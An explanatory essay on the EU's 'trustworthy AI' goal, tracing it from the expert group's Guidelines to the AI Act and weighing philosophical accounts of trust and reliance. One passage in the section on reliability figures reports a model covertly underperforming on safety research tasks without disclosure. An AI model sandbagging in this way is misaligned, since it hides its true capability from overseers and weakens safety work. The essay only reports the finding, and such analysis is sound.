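# Why "trustworthy AI" is a contested policy goal

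## What the European Union means by trustworthy AI

The European Union calls the goal of its artificial intelligence policy "trustworthy AI". The phrase came from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent group of 52 members that the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, set up in June 2018. On 8 April 2019 the group presented its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The Commission drew on the Guidelines when it planned legislation in 2020. In 2024 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which pass EU laws together, wrote the phrase into the first article of the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI. They amended the Act in 2026.

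The EU reasons that if developers make AI trustworthy, people will trust it and therefore use it, and society will get benefits such as more precise medical diagnosis and higher economic growth. This reasoning explains why trust matters to the EU, even though it is a slightly unusual concern for a product law. It also lets the EU treat protecting people from AI and getting more of them to adopt it as a single aim.

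### From trustworthiness to uptake

The introduction to the expert group's Guidelines warns that unless AI systems and the human beings behind them are demonstrably worthy of trust, unwanted consequences may follow and people may hold back from using the systems. Society may then lose benefits that the group thought potentially vast. The word "demonstrably" matters because a system could deserve trust without anyone outside the company being able to know it, and the public would then have no grounds for trusting it.

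Ten months later, the European Commission acted on this warning in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a consultation document that set out options for legislation. Its subtitle is "A European approach to excellence and trust". The Commission wrote that people should be able to trust digital technology, and added, "Trustworthiness is also a prerequisite for its uptake." It also saw a commercial opportunity, because Europe's attachment to the rule of law and its record of building safe aircraft, cars and medical equipment might help it do well in a market where buyers care about trust.

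The Commission planned an "ecosystem of excellence", which would supply money, research centres and skills, and an "ecosystem of trust", which would consist of rules. The rules were meant to give citizens the confidence to use AI, and to give companies and public bodies the legal certainty to innovate with it. Legal certainty is different from confidence in AI, because a firm that knows which rules apply to its product can plan regardless of what it thinks of AI.

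The European Commission linked trust to use most plainly in the chapter on regulation, where it wrote that "lack of trust is a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", alongside a lack of investment and skills. It cited no survey or study for this, although the same document has footnotes for the volume of the world's data and for investment in AI by continent. The claim may still be true, but it needs evidence from elsewhere. According to the Commission, citizens lacked trust because they feared they would be powerless to defend their rights against systems that the operator understands and they do not, and because they worried about unintended effects and malicious use.

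The Commission's remedy was a clear regulatory framework, which it said would build trust among consumers and businesses and "therefore speed up the uptake of the technology". The expert group had based trust on systems and people that deserve it, whereas the Commission based it on the existence of rules. The two accounts are compatible only if the rules make systems more trustworthy and the public knows that they do.

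The Commission listed the eventual benefits as better health care, fewer breakdowns of household machinery, safer and cleaner transport, new products for European industry, and cheaper public services. It thought Europe was falling behind in the investment that would bring them. About €3.2 billion went into AI in Europe in 2016, compared with around €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia.

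The White Paper leaves the word "uptake" ambiguous. Someone who distrusts a health app may well choose not to download it. But the Commission also called it essential that public administrations, hospitals, utilities and transport services "rapidly begin to deploy" AI, and it proposed an "Adopt AI programme" to support public purchasing. When a hospital buys a diagnostic program, the patient may never get a say. The Commission expected that AI systems would increasingly make, or help make, decisions about citizens. In those cases uptake can go ahead without the trust of the people it affects, so the chain from trust to uptake is most plausible when the people who must trust the system also decide whether to use it.

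The Commission also described the ecosystem of trust as "a policy objective in itself". On that view, trustworthy AI would be worth having even if it did not increase adoption.

### Components, principles and requirements

The expert group's two tasks were to write ethics guidelines and to make recommendations on policy and investment, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group's work. The group issued a first draft of the Guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the final text in April 2019. The final text moves from the abstract to the concrete, starting with components, followed by principles, requirements, and a list of questions for practitioners.

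The European Commission's web page for *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists three components of trustworthy AI. It should be lawful, respecting all applicable laws and regulations, and ethical, respecting ethical principles and values. It should also be robust, both technically and with regard to its social environment, because AI built with good intentions can still cause accidental harm. The expert group considered all three components necessary and none sufficient alone.

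The group included lawfulness in its definition of trustworthy AI, but it assumed that developers and users would obey the laws that already applied to them and gave guidance only on the ethical and robust components. A company could therefore follow all the guidance and still break the law, in which case its system would fail the group's own definition. The Guidelines are also voluntary, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had already stated that they were not meant as a substitute for regulation.

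For the ethical component, the group derived four principles from the fundamental rights in the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. Respect for human autonomy means that AI systems should not coerce, deceive or manipulate people, and should leave them room for meaningful choice. Prevention of harm covers both mental and physical harm, and includes paying special attention to vulnerable people. Substantive fairness means a just distribution of benefits and burdens and freedom from unfair bias, while procedural fairness means that people can contest a decision and seek redress. Explicability means that a system's purposes and capabilities should be disclosed, and that people affected by a decision should be able to get an explanation of it as far as possible.

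The group admitted that these principles can conflict. Its example was predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Such software may prevent harm, but may do so through surveillance that restricts people's liberty. The group offered no formula for resolving these conflicts. It asked practitioners to reason about the trade-offs openly and document them, which leaves others to decide much of what "ethical" means.

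The seven requirements turn the principles into things an organisation can act on. The European Commission's page lists them as requirements that AI systems "should meet in order to be deemed trustworthy". Suppose that a clinic buys a program that uses a photograph of a mole to estimate the risk that it is cancerous.

- Human agency and oversight: people should be able to make informed decisions, and someone should supervise the system. The group named three arrangements. With a "human in the loop", a doctor can step in on every single result. With a "human on the loop", people shape the design and monitor the program while it runs. With a "human in command", someone looks at the program's effects as a whole and decides when to use it, or whether to use it at all.
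- Technical robustness and safety: the program should be accurate, reliable, reproducible and hard to attack, and the clinic should have a fallback plan for the day it fails.
- Privacy and data governance: the clinic and the manufacturer should protect the photographs, control who has access to them, and look after the quality and integrity of the data.
- Transparency: it should be possible to trace how the program arrived at a result and to explain it in terms that suit the listener, whether doctor or patient. Patients should know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are. The group wanted openness about business models too.
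- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the program should work on dark skin as well as on light skin, people with disabilities should be able to use it, and those it affects should have a part in its development.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the benefits should extend to future generations, and developers should take the environment and other living beings into account.
- Accountability: auditors should be able to examine the algorithm, the data and the design process, and a patient harmed by a wrong result should have an accessible way to get redress.

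These requirements differ greatly in kind. An engineer can test in an afternoon whether the program gives the same estimate twice for the same photograph. Whether a patient can get redress depends on the clinic, the manufacturer, their insurers and the courts, and no change to the software can provide it. Environmental well-being is harder still to assess, because the assessor would have to decide how far to trace the effects and what to weigh them against.

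The expert group applied trustworthiness to the software and to all the actors and processes around it throughout its life cycle, including the people who build it, the firms that sell it and the institutions that use and supervise it. The group compared AI with aviation, nuclear power and food safety, where public trust rests on the whole arrangement of manufacturers, operators and inspectors and hardly at all on any single component. In the glossary, the group conceded that people do not usually speak of trusting machines, and explained that it also meant trust in the people and processes involved.

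This affects how much force some of the criticism has. A philosopher who objects that it makes no sense to trust a machine can cite the document's title and the Commission's summary, in which "AI systems" are what should be deemed trustworthy. A defender can cite the fuller text, in which the machine is one part of what has to deserve trust. Both readings of the Guidelines are correct, because the group used "trustworthy" for both software and the institutions around it and never quite explained how the trustworthiness of one depends on that of the other.

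### From a checklist to Article 1

The most concrete part of the Guidelines was an assessment list, a set of questions under each requirement, which the group published as a pilot. The Commission endorsed the seven requirements in a policy statement. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019) recorded that stakeholders had generally welcomed the practical nature of the group's guidance. Over 350 organisations took part in the pilot of the assessment list, which ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and gathered feedback through an open survey, in-depth interviews and an online forum.

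According to the European Commission, feedback from the pilot showed that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements, but that in many economic sectors no legislation specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. This gave the Commission a reason to go beyond voluntary ethics guidelines and a rough idea of where the law had gaps.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the revised list, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)*, on 17 July 2020. It is available as a document and a web tool for organisations that develop, deploy, buy or use AI. An organisation answers the questions about its own system, and nobody checks the answers. The group's members stated in a disclaimer that they "do not offer any guarantee" that a system assessed in this way complies with the seven requirements, and they declined all liability for losses from relying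 on the outcome.

Such a disclaimer is ordinary legal caution, but it also shows ALTAI's limits as a self-assessment tool. Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020), a law-firm blog post, noted that the list was not mandatory, that organisations could add or ignore elements as they saw fit, and that companies did not yet have a self-certification scheme to signal that they followed it. ALTAI may well help a conscientious developer find problems, but it gives patients and job applicants no evidence to examine, so it does little to make AI systems "demonstrably" worthy of trust, as the expert group's own warning said they must be.

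The Commission had already proposed stronger measures in the White Paper, five months before ALTAI. High-risk applications would have to meet mandatory requirements and pass a conformity assessment (a check that a product meets the legal requirements) before going on sale. For all other applications, the Commission suggested a voluntary quality label, which would let companies "signal that their AI-enabled products and services are trustworthy". Companies that chose to use the label would be bound by its requirements. The Commission expected the label to increase users' trust and promote uptake. This is the same chain of reasoning as before, with the label standing in for the knowledge that users lack.

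By the time of the White Paper, the meaning of "trustworthy" had begun to broaden. On its pages about the expert group, the Commission describes the White Paper as "largely inspired" by the group's work, but the paper uses the word in several ways. In one passage, trustworthy AI means AI "based on European values and rules". In another, a system must be technically robust and accurate "in order to be trustworthy". In the passage on labels, a trustworthy product is one that meets benchmarks beyond the ordinary legal obligations. These uses can be reconciled with the three components with some effort, but a manufacturer who wanted to call a product trustworthy would find different requirements in each passage.

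The AI Act put the phrase into law. As the European Commission's *Article 1* page reproduces it, the law has the purpose of improving the internal market and promoting "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". It is also supposed to encourage innovation and give people strong protection against harm to their health, safety and fundamental rights. Recital 1, in the text from the Council of the European Union (2024), has nearly the same words. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the head of an EU law in which the legislators explain their reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own.)

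Article 1 of the AI Act mentions trustworthy AI and its uptake but not trust, the state of mind that was supposed to connect them. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines dozens of terms, including "risk" and "provider", but not "trustworthy".

Readers have to look for the meaning in the recitals and the Guidelines they refer to. Under Recital 7, as reproduced in Prighter's *AI Act*, a compliance firm's online copy of the law, the common rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account. In Recital 27 the legislators listed the expert group's seven requirements but called them "seven non-binding ethical principles". They encouraged companies, researchers and standards bodies to draw on these principles for voluntary best practices and standards, and wanted them to serve as a basis for codes of conduct under the Act. In Recital 165 they wrote that if developers of systems that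 are not high-risk voluntarily follow the Act's requirements, this may lead to a larger uptake of ethical and trustworthy AI. They also encouraged developers of all systems to apply further elements of the Guidelines voluntarily.

The expert group set out seven requirements in a non-binding document. The AI Act is binding, but it refers to the seven as principles and does not make them binding as such. Its enforceable duties overlap with several of them, including human oversight and robustness, and apply mainly to systems above a certain level of risk. A provider can therefore meet every duty the Act places on it without meeting the expert group's full standard, yet Article 1 uses the word "trustworthy" for both.

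### Reliance, trust, trustworthiness and warranted trust

The policy documents move quickly between trust and trustworthiness, which philosophers who write about trust are careful to distinguish. Suppose a patient comes to a clinic with a mole that has changed shape. The doctor photographs it, runs an AI program on the image, looks at the result and tells the patient that there is nothing to worry about.

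Reliance means acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform, without assuming goodwill or duty on its part. The doctor relies on the program roughly as she relies on the clinic's scales. She has seen it work, expects it to work today, and plans her appointments accordingly.

Trust is an attitude of accepting vulnerability to another. A patient who trusts her doctor's diagnosis cannot check it and knows, if she thinks about it, that a careless or greedy doctor could seriously harm her, but she goes home reassured anyway. On many accounts, trust is more than reliance because it can be betrayed. A doctor whose scales turn out to be two kilos off will be annoyed, but it would make no sense to feel wronged by them. The patient would rightly feel wronged if she found out that the doctor had made the diagnosis without looking at the photograph of her condition.

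Being trustworthy means deserving trust, whether or not anyone gives it. A careful and honest doctor is trustworthy before she sees her first patient, and she remains so if a false rumour later drives her patients away.

Warranted trust, or well-placed trust, is trust that matches how trustworthy its object is. A patient's trust in a charming quack is unwarranted, however strong it is. Patients need to trust good doctors and avoid quacks, but they can seldom observe trustworthiness directly, so they rely on signs such as a medical licence, a friend's experience, or the way the doctor answers a question.

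With these terms, trustworthiness seems less certain to lead to uptake. The manufacturer can double the program's accuracy without any patient noticing, which raises trustworthiness but not trust. An advertising campaign can make patients more trusting without improving the program's accuracy. The clinic can also run the program at every appointment without asking patients, which produces high uptake but requires neither trust nor trustworthiness. Uptake figures alone would not distinguish these cases, and only patients whose trust depends on the quality of the program and of the people behind it have what the expert group wanted.

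Philosophers disagree about whether a program can be trusted or only relied on, and whether any government can deliberately create trust. Political theorists ask whose values should set the standard when people disagree about values in good faith, and when people affected by AI are right to distrust it. Lawyers and social scientists argue about whether the Guidelines served to delay binding rules, whether the AI Act misrepresents acceptable risk as trustworthiness, and whether certificates, seals and liability rules give the public good reason to trust AI.

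## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI triage program that ranks arriving patients by urgency. A woman comes in with nausea and an aching jaw. The program puts her near the bottom of the queue, the nurse follows the ranking, and four hours later a doctor finds that she has had a heart attack. The program caught nearly all heart attacks in the manufacturer's tests, but most of its training records came from men, who are less likely than women to have symptoms like hers.

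Sceptics about trust in AI think that the program let the woman down only in the sense in which a broken lift lets down the people stuck inside it. In their view nobody could have trusted the program in the first place, so making AI "trustworthy" is a confused goal. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Trust differs from reliance because someone who trusts can suffer betrayal, whereas someone who merely relies can only suffer disappointment.
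2. Only something with motives or obligations can betray anyone.
3. AI systems have neither motives nor obligations.
4. Therefore, people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

If AI systems can only be relied on, not trusted, then calling one untrustworthy is as much a mistake as calling it trustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues reject the sceptics' argument in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (2023), but say that on the sceptics' view, using either word would be like ascribing colours to numbers.

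### The case for reliance only

The first premise goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier, who asked in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) how trusting people differs from merely relying on them. In one of her examples, Immanuel Kant's neighbours use his regular habits as a clock. If he slept in one day, they might be disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits, not his good will. Baier first defines trust as accepted vulnerability to another person's possible but unexpected ill will, or lack of good will.

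Reliance in this sense is distinct from trust, rather than a weak form of it. Baier imagines shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food in the local shop. They no longer trust their fellow customers, but may still rely on them not to poison the food, because new security guards will frighten off would-be poisoners. The sceptics can therefore accept that a doctor should rely heavily on a good program.

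Baier contrasted two ways of depending on people, and in 1996 the philosopher Karen Jones applied the contrast to machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her as saying that people can rely on machinery but that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". She counted firms and government bodies as agents. The words "or artificial" could also include a machine that is an agent, so the sceptics need a separate argument that today's AI is not one.

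Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, supplied one. Ryan took five components of trust from the philosophical literature. The person who trusts is confident that the other party will do something, believes it competent to do so, is vulnerable to what it does, may feel betrayed if it fails, and may expect it to act from a certain kind of motive. AI can satisfy the first three, since passengers can be confident in a competent self-driving car and are certainly vulnerable to it. Whether the last two matter depends on the account of trust, and Ryan tested AI against three:

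- On the rational account, to trust is to predict from the evidence that someone will perform, and motives are irrelevant. The hospital's managers could trust the triage program in this sense after reading the test results.
- On the affective account, the trusted party must have good will towards the person who trusts and be moved by the thought that she is counting on it. The program produced a ranking, and it made no difference to the program that a frightened woman depended on it.
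- On the normative account, the trusted party ought to do what is expected of it, and it must be able to understand that expectation and take the blame for a failure. The woman can blame the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer, but there would be no point in blaming the software.

AI satisfies only the rational account of trust, on which people can trust someone whose behaviour they can predict. Ryan denied that this account describes trust. If an employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions, they can predict his behaviour, so on this account they can trust him, which seems wrong. Ryan also followed the philosopher Onora O'Neill in pointing out that people sometimes trust those with a poor record, as when they sign a peace treaty with someone who has broken earlier promises. Ryan concluded that the field should speak of "reliable AI" and ask instead whether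 the organisations that use AI are trustworthy.

Ryan's argument depends heavily on dismissing the rational account of trust, and that dismissal rests on intuitions about cases. An economist who treats trust as a calculated risk could keep using the word that way. The argument also covers only narrow AI, systems built for specific or limited tasks. Many current systems are much more general, but Ryan's reasons, that AI feels nothing and cannot answer for what it does, would apply to them too unless their generality has changed either fact.

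In a 2019 newspaper article, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU's expert group, called the guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" and wrote, "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)" (quoted in Freiman, 2022, *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*). Metzinger also attacked the way the group had drafted its Guidelines, but his conceptual objection does not depend on that criticism. He also warned that an untrustworthy company or government with good, robust AI could do wrong more effectively. A hospital that wanted to turn away patients who could not pay would be better able to do so with a highly accurate triage program.

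### Trust as not asking questions

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen agrees with Baier that trust is more than reliance, but places the difference in the truster's state of mind. For Nguyen, to trust something is to rely on it without asking whether it will do its job. The truster is disposed to accept immediately that it will perform and to dismiss questions about accepting this. These dispositions usually withstand passing doubts, but strong evidence can overcome them.

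A person can trust something that has no mind. A beginning climber relies on her rope for her life, but she may worry about it at every move even if she knows that modern ropes do not break in standard conditions. One training method has climbers go a little above their last anchor and jump, repeatedly, until falling bores them. After that, they stop thinking about the rope and can attend to the climb. A beginner who trains this way relied on the rope all along, so the trust she gains must be something other than reliance.

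Nguyen describes a similar change after a head-on car crash. Nguyen thought no worse of other drivers' good will and had to rely on them just as much, but was now constantly suspicious while driving.

Nguyen points out that earthquake survivors write of being betrayed by the ground. Their accounts bear on whether people can trust an object such as a rope, since a rope that can be trusted should also be able to betray someone, which sounds odd. Nguyen's explanation is that people build some things into their own functioning, much as they do their hands and memory. When such a thing fails, they feel alienated from what seemed to be part of them, which Nguyen regards as a type of betrayal, or something close to it. A car whose steering suddenly fails provokes a sharper reaction than a collapsing bookshelf, which is merely annoying. A payroll clerk who neglects her duties may make an employee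 furious without making him feel betrayed, even though she has the kind of motives and obligations that are central to most theories of trust.

The nurse at the hospital probably trusted the program in this sense. She had stopped checking its rankings after months of sensible ones, and she may now feel as people do when their memory fails. The patient may not have known the program existed.

Nguyen does not think that ropes deserve moral criticism, and offers trust in objects as a second form of trust alongside the older one. So the first premise may be true only of trust between people. The beginner and the experienced climber plainly have different attitudes to the rope, which the sceptics' two categories do not distinguish. This is so even if, as a sceptic can answer, betrayal by the ground is only a metaphor.

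Some writers on medical AI define trust as a doctor's willingness to rely on a system without gathering further information about it. Zanotti and colleagues doubt that the absence of monitoring is enough to distinguish trust from reliance. They also think such disputes soon become clashes of intuition, because philosophers disagree about which relationships count as trust.

Nguyen's account has a more serious limitation for the EU's purposes. It explains how a nurse can trust a program but not when the program deserves her trust, because she can hold an unquestioning attitude towards a terrible program as easily as towards a good one.

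### Obligations that come from a function

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Simion and Kelp (2023) agree with the sceptics that deserving trust requires more than reliability. They argue that it also requires obligations, but that something can have obligations without having a mind. If they are right, AI systems do have obligations, so the third premise is false even if the second is true. A sceptic who insists that only moral obligations count would have to add the word "moral" to the second premise and defend that version.

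One argument starts from Katherine Hawley's view that a trustworthy person avoids leaving commitments unfulfilled, whatever her motives. One might extend this view to AI by treating a program's design as its commitments. But suppose a program for detecting cancer cannot recognise the simplest tumours because of a design flaw. It does everything its design requires, so it would count as no less trustworthy than a program that can recognise them. The same would be true of a program designed to crash whenever it encountered a simple tumour.

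Simion and Kelp avoid this result by distinguishing two sources of a thing's function. A design function comes from the designer's intentions, while an etiological function comes from a history of success. Hearts have the etiological function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so, which benefited their owners and helps explain why hearts still exist. A knife has both kinds of function, since its maker meant it to cut and people keep making knives because earlier ones cut well. Each kind of function brings norms for working properly, and when these conflict, the etiological norms override the design norms.

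Programs of this type exist partly because they have succeeded in recognising tumours, so the flawed cancer program fails an obligation to recognise them, even though its designers never gave it that obligation. An AI system is trustworthy at a task to the degree that it is disposed to meet its function-based obligations. How strong the disposition must be before someone can truthfully call the system "trustworthy" depends on the context, including the speaker's practical interests.

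The triage program fails in the same way. Hospitals use such programs to identify patients who cannot wait, and some of those patients are women whose heart attacks cause jaw pain. Simion and Kelp can call this program less trustworthy than one that recognises heart attacks in both sexes, without supposing that either program cares about anybody.

Simion and Kelp's theory can also give a reason for lists such as the expert group's seven requirements, which they think lack one. Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI* (2023), counts this as a strength of the theory. But the theory does not support the same requirements for every system. Simion and Kelp think that a program that scores creditworthiness should be explainable, because people who are refused mortgages need to know how to improve their scores. They think a diagnostic program need not be particularly explainable to patients, who would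 understand little of the explanation anyway. The expert group asked for explanations that suit the listener and made no exception for medicine.

Choi was one of four philosophers who commented on the theory in the same journal. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, found it elegant for cancer-detection programs, whose function is to represent how things are. But Carter doubted that it extends easily to systems with other kinds of functions, and feared that it would count too many of them as untrustworthy. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, instead required the technology to be reliable and the other agents involved to be trustworthy. Another commentator proposed deriving a system's obligations from the norms that should govern its role in a social practice.

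Kelp and Simion (2024) responded to all four in *Trustworthy AI*, and they still present the theory as an account of how an AI can itself be trustworthy. The threshold varies with context, so they could require a weaker disposition when a task is very hard, which gives them some room to answer Carter's worry.

Another problem with appealing to a history of success is that the success may not have benefited patients. Suppose hospitals keep buying triage programs mainly because the programs save on nurses' wages. The savings then explain why such programs continue to exist, and a program that saves money while missing heart attacks could be meeting its main obligation. Simion and Kelp write that AI should be safe and just insofar as being so is part of functioning in the way that explains its continued existence. That makes the obligation to be just depend on why people keep the system. Basing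 the obligations on the norms that *should* govern emergency medicine avoids this problem, but somebody then has to decide what those norms are.

It is also doubtful that obligations based on a thing's function make betrayal possible. A failing heart violates the norms for hearts, but the patient has no grievance against it. A sceptic could accept everything Simion and Kelp say about functions and still call the result reliability at the right task rather than trustworthiness, though this would be better than reliability at whatever task the manufacturer chose to test.

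### What reliability figures leave out

Hardly anyone in this debate claims that current AI has feelings or a conscience. Zanotti and colleagues assume that today's systems lack motives, will and moral obligations, so they accept most of the third premise. But they object to concluding from this that AI belongs in the same category as lifts and thermostats, and that the language of reliance covers everything people need to worry about.

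Passengers can judge a lift mostly by its failure rate, since it does not break down more often for some passengers than for others. AI systems work with much less human guidance than a lift, and often nobody can reconstruct how a system got from its input to its output. Zanotti and colleagues give the example of programs that detect skin cancer. In tests these are comparable to doctors and in many cases outperform them, but some do significantly worse on dark skin. If most of the test patients are light-skinned, this will not show in the average score, just as the triage program's weakness with women did not show in its excellent score.

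More autonomy allows more such gaps. Baier observed that when people entrust something to others, they usually leave them some discretion about how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple exceeds what the parents entrusted to him, however good his intentions. AI agents that choose their own steps in long tasks have something like this discretion, and how well they use it can depend on the task's purpose. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that on matched coding tasks it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research.

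This does not refute the third premise as the sceptics mean it. Ryan allowed that engineers might program motivational states into AI, but still denied that anything would matter to it. However, a state that steers a system's behaviour as a motive would is enough to make a single reliability figure misleading, so the hospital would want to know about it whether or not the system feels anything.

The sceptics can reply that the hospital needs more reliability figures, not a new concept, because testers can measure any gap once they discover it. This seems right, but it offers little protection against gaps that nobody has thought to look for. With people, judgements of character help to predict behaviour that no one has tested, because a nurse who is honest about small mistakes will probably be honest about large ones. It is unclear how far an AI system's good behaviour carries over to new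 situations in this way, and finding out will take experiments rather than a definition of trust.

### Trusting the people behind the program

Most sceptics think that the woman in the emergency department can trust the people and institutions that built, sold, bought and supervised the program. As Freiman explains, they treat "trust in technology" as a figure of speech, so in their view someone who crosses a bridge without fear is trusting the people who built and maintain it. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argued in 2018 that companies can keep records of who did what and why, and that if damage can be traced to human beings through these records, there is no reason to trust the AI.

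Some philosophers have suggested that people can trust a mixed group of humans and machines, and so trust the machines as members of it. One of their examples is a passenger who resents an airline for bad service without resenting any particular employee. Ryan replied that if trust in the airline does not extend to each employee, there is no reason it should extend to the software.

If trust belongs with people and institutions, then whether anyone betrayed the woman depends on what they knew and did. If the manufacturer knew that its records came mostly from men and kept quiet, it betrayed her. The hospital also betrayed her if it promised that a nurse would check every ranking but left the nurse no time to do so. But if everyone took reasonable care and the program had a weakness that no one in the field had yet noticed, nobody betrayed her, even though her injury is the same.

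Knowing that the people behind an AI system are trustworthy is not enough to show that the system is reliable. Nguyen notes that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope learns little from the manufacturer's good intentions, because the climber needs to know what has happened to that particular rope since it was made. The makers of a machine-learning system may also not understand how it works, so an honest manufacturer can unknowingly sell a bad program. This supports Song's combination of reliable technology and trustworthy people, which requires separate evidence for each.

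Freiman is more concerned with what happens if people ignore the philosophers and keep calling machines trustworthy. They may begin to treat a machine as if it had a moral character and hold it responsible when something goes wrong. The machine cannot bear responsibility, while the people who designed, deployed, audited and maintained it escape proper moral and legal scrutiny. At the hospital, a spokesman might announce that "the algorithm made an error", and the inquiry might end there.

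The warning is plausible, but it is a prediction about how people will behave, and Freiman supports it with conceptual argument rather than cases in which it has come true. Ryan's example of self-driving cars provides mixed evidence. By 2020 manufacturers were acknowledging responsibility for their vehicles despite all the talk of autonomous machines, but Ryan thought they would probably blame the car's own decisions if they could get away with it. Whether they can depends largely on liability law, which can assign responsibility without classifying the car as trustworthy or untrustworthy.

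Freiman did not expect the term "trustworthy AI" to disappear, because policymakers in the United States, China and the EU had already adopted it. Freiman thought correcting everyone who used it would waste limited resources, and preferred that philosophers examine the institutions and the distribution of power around AI.

Zanotti and colleagues want to keep the term "trustworthy AI". They ask what purpose the notion should serve, rather than whether AI fits a theory of human trust. In the expert group's Guidelines, accuracy and resistance to attack come under just one of the seven requirements. Zanotti and colleagues conclude that the notion's purpose is to add ethical features, such as fairness and transparency, that "reliable" leaves out.

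They therefore propose two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI, with a common core. Both require reliability and something more that gives a degree of assurance to a person who is vulnerable and cannot be certain of the outcome. Between people this might be good will or moral obligation, while with AI it is fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. On this view the triage program was already untrustworthy before the woman arrived, because its training data under-represented people like her and a nurse who no longer checked its rankings provided no real oversight.

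One could object that they have just redefined the word. They answer that the two notions share enough to justify a common name, and that AI warrants its own notion because, unlike thermostats, it makes high-risk decisions with considerable autonomy. They also consider extending "reliance" to include ethical features, to keep responsibility with humans. They think this could do the opposite by encouraging people to treat ethics as something engineers can settle at the design stage.

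That is a fair criticism of the alternative, but the word "trustworthy" can still mislead. Philosophers can distinguish two notions of trust, but a patient who reads that a program is trustworthy will take the word in its ordinary sense and may reasonably conclude that someone is looking out for her. If the word refers only to properties of the software, it does not imply that anyone is.

### What the dispute changes for policy

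If only people and institutions can be trustworthy, examining the triage program can show at most that it is reliable and fair. An assessor would also have to ask whether the manufacturer reports faults promptly and whether the hospital gives its nurses time to disagree with the program. The expert group's Guidelines allow for such questions, but someone who read only Article 1 of the AI Act could easily think "trustworthy" describes the product alone.

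Nguyen's account suggests that two of the expert group's aims, public trust in AI and human oversight, conflict. If trusting a program means no longer questioning it, a nurse who is supposed to check every ranking must not trust the program, at least while she is checking. But Nguyen allows that someone can trust a source in particular cases while questioning its reliability in general. A memory researcher, for example, studies how memory fails and still acts on her own memories. The hospital could reduce the conflict by dividing the work in a similar way, with the nurse accepting most individual rankings and auditors regularly comparing the program's record for men and women. If the hospital depends on the nurse to catch individual errors, however, encouraging her to trust the program makes that oversight worse.

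The choice of theory also affects what patients can demand. A hospital that followed Simion and Kelp could decide that its triage program needs to give patients very little explanation, since they do not come to the hospital to understand the program. Zanotti and colleagues would want the program to be reasonably transparent and, where this is hard to achieve, would want people to keep assessing it while it is in use.

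Much of what would have helped the woman does not depend on whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on. Ryan wants companies to take measures against harm and to answer for it when it happens, and Zanotti and colleagues want training and test data to represent the people on whom a system will be used. The manufacturer could have published separate results for women, and the hospital could have told the nurse to look again at anyone whose symptoms did not fit the usual pattern. Legislators can require such measures without deciding whether a program can betray anyone. Replacing "trustworthy" with "reliable" in Article 1 of the AI Act would not change the manufacturer's enforceable duties, which other articles set out.

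## Why trust cannot be produced on demand

A law can require a manufacturer to test its triage program on women and a hospital to give its nurses time to disagree with the rankings. Either measure might have helped the woman with the aching jaw, but neither would necessarily have made her trust the program. The European Commission's plan depends on the trust of people like her, because in the White Paper the Commission expects rules to build trust and trust to speed up uptake. A government can regulate what companies and hospitals do, but it has much less control over how patients judge the result, and their trust depends on that judgment.

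### Why the attitude does not follow orders

The philosopher Onora O'Neill explains in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that direct methods of obtaining trust fail because the other party in a transaction gives or withholds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that people may not be able to will themselves to trust someone without any evidence that the person is trustworthy.

If the hospital had offered the woman €500 to trust the program, she could have signed a form saying she did and waited quietly in the queue. But if she suspected that the program overlooked women, the money would not have removed her suspicion, because it has no bearing on whether the program ranks her correctly, and she might even have wondered why the hospital was paying.

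Nguyen's climber sets out to trust her rope and succeeds by deciding to jump, which tests the rope each time. Her trust comes from the falls it has held rather than directly from her decision to trust it, so she is not an exception.

People can still influence what others trust, sometimes without good evidence. O'Neill's example is Bernard Madoff, who stole billions that supposedly canny professionals had entrusted to him. She observes that trust is valuable to those who place it only if it is well placed, though misplaced trust can be valuable to people who dupe others. A government that wants citizens to trust AI can therefore give them evidence, or it can use persuasion that would work equally well for a bad system.

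### Enforcing trustworthy conduct

Governments have more power over trustworthiness than over trust. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, take from Russell Hardin's book *Trust & Trustworthiness* (2002) the idea that institutions can enforce trustworthiness, for example through contracts, or through audits backed by the threat of sanctions. A manufacturer that would lose its market for hiding a fault has a reason to report it, whether or not its managers care about patients. Large societies depend on such arrangements because people constantly deal with strangers whose character they cannot know. Laux and colleagues regard the AI Act as an attempt to enforce trustworthiness this way.

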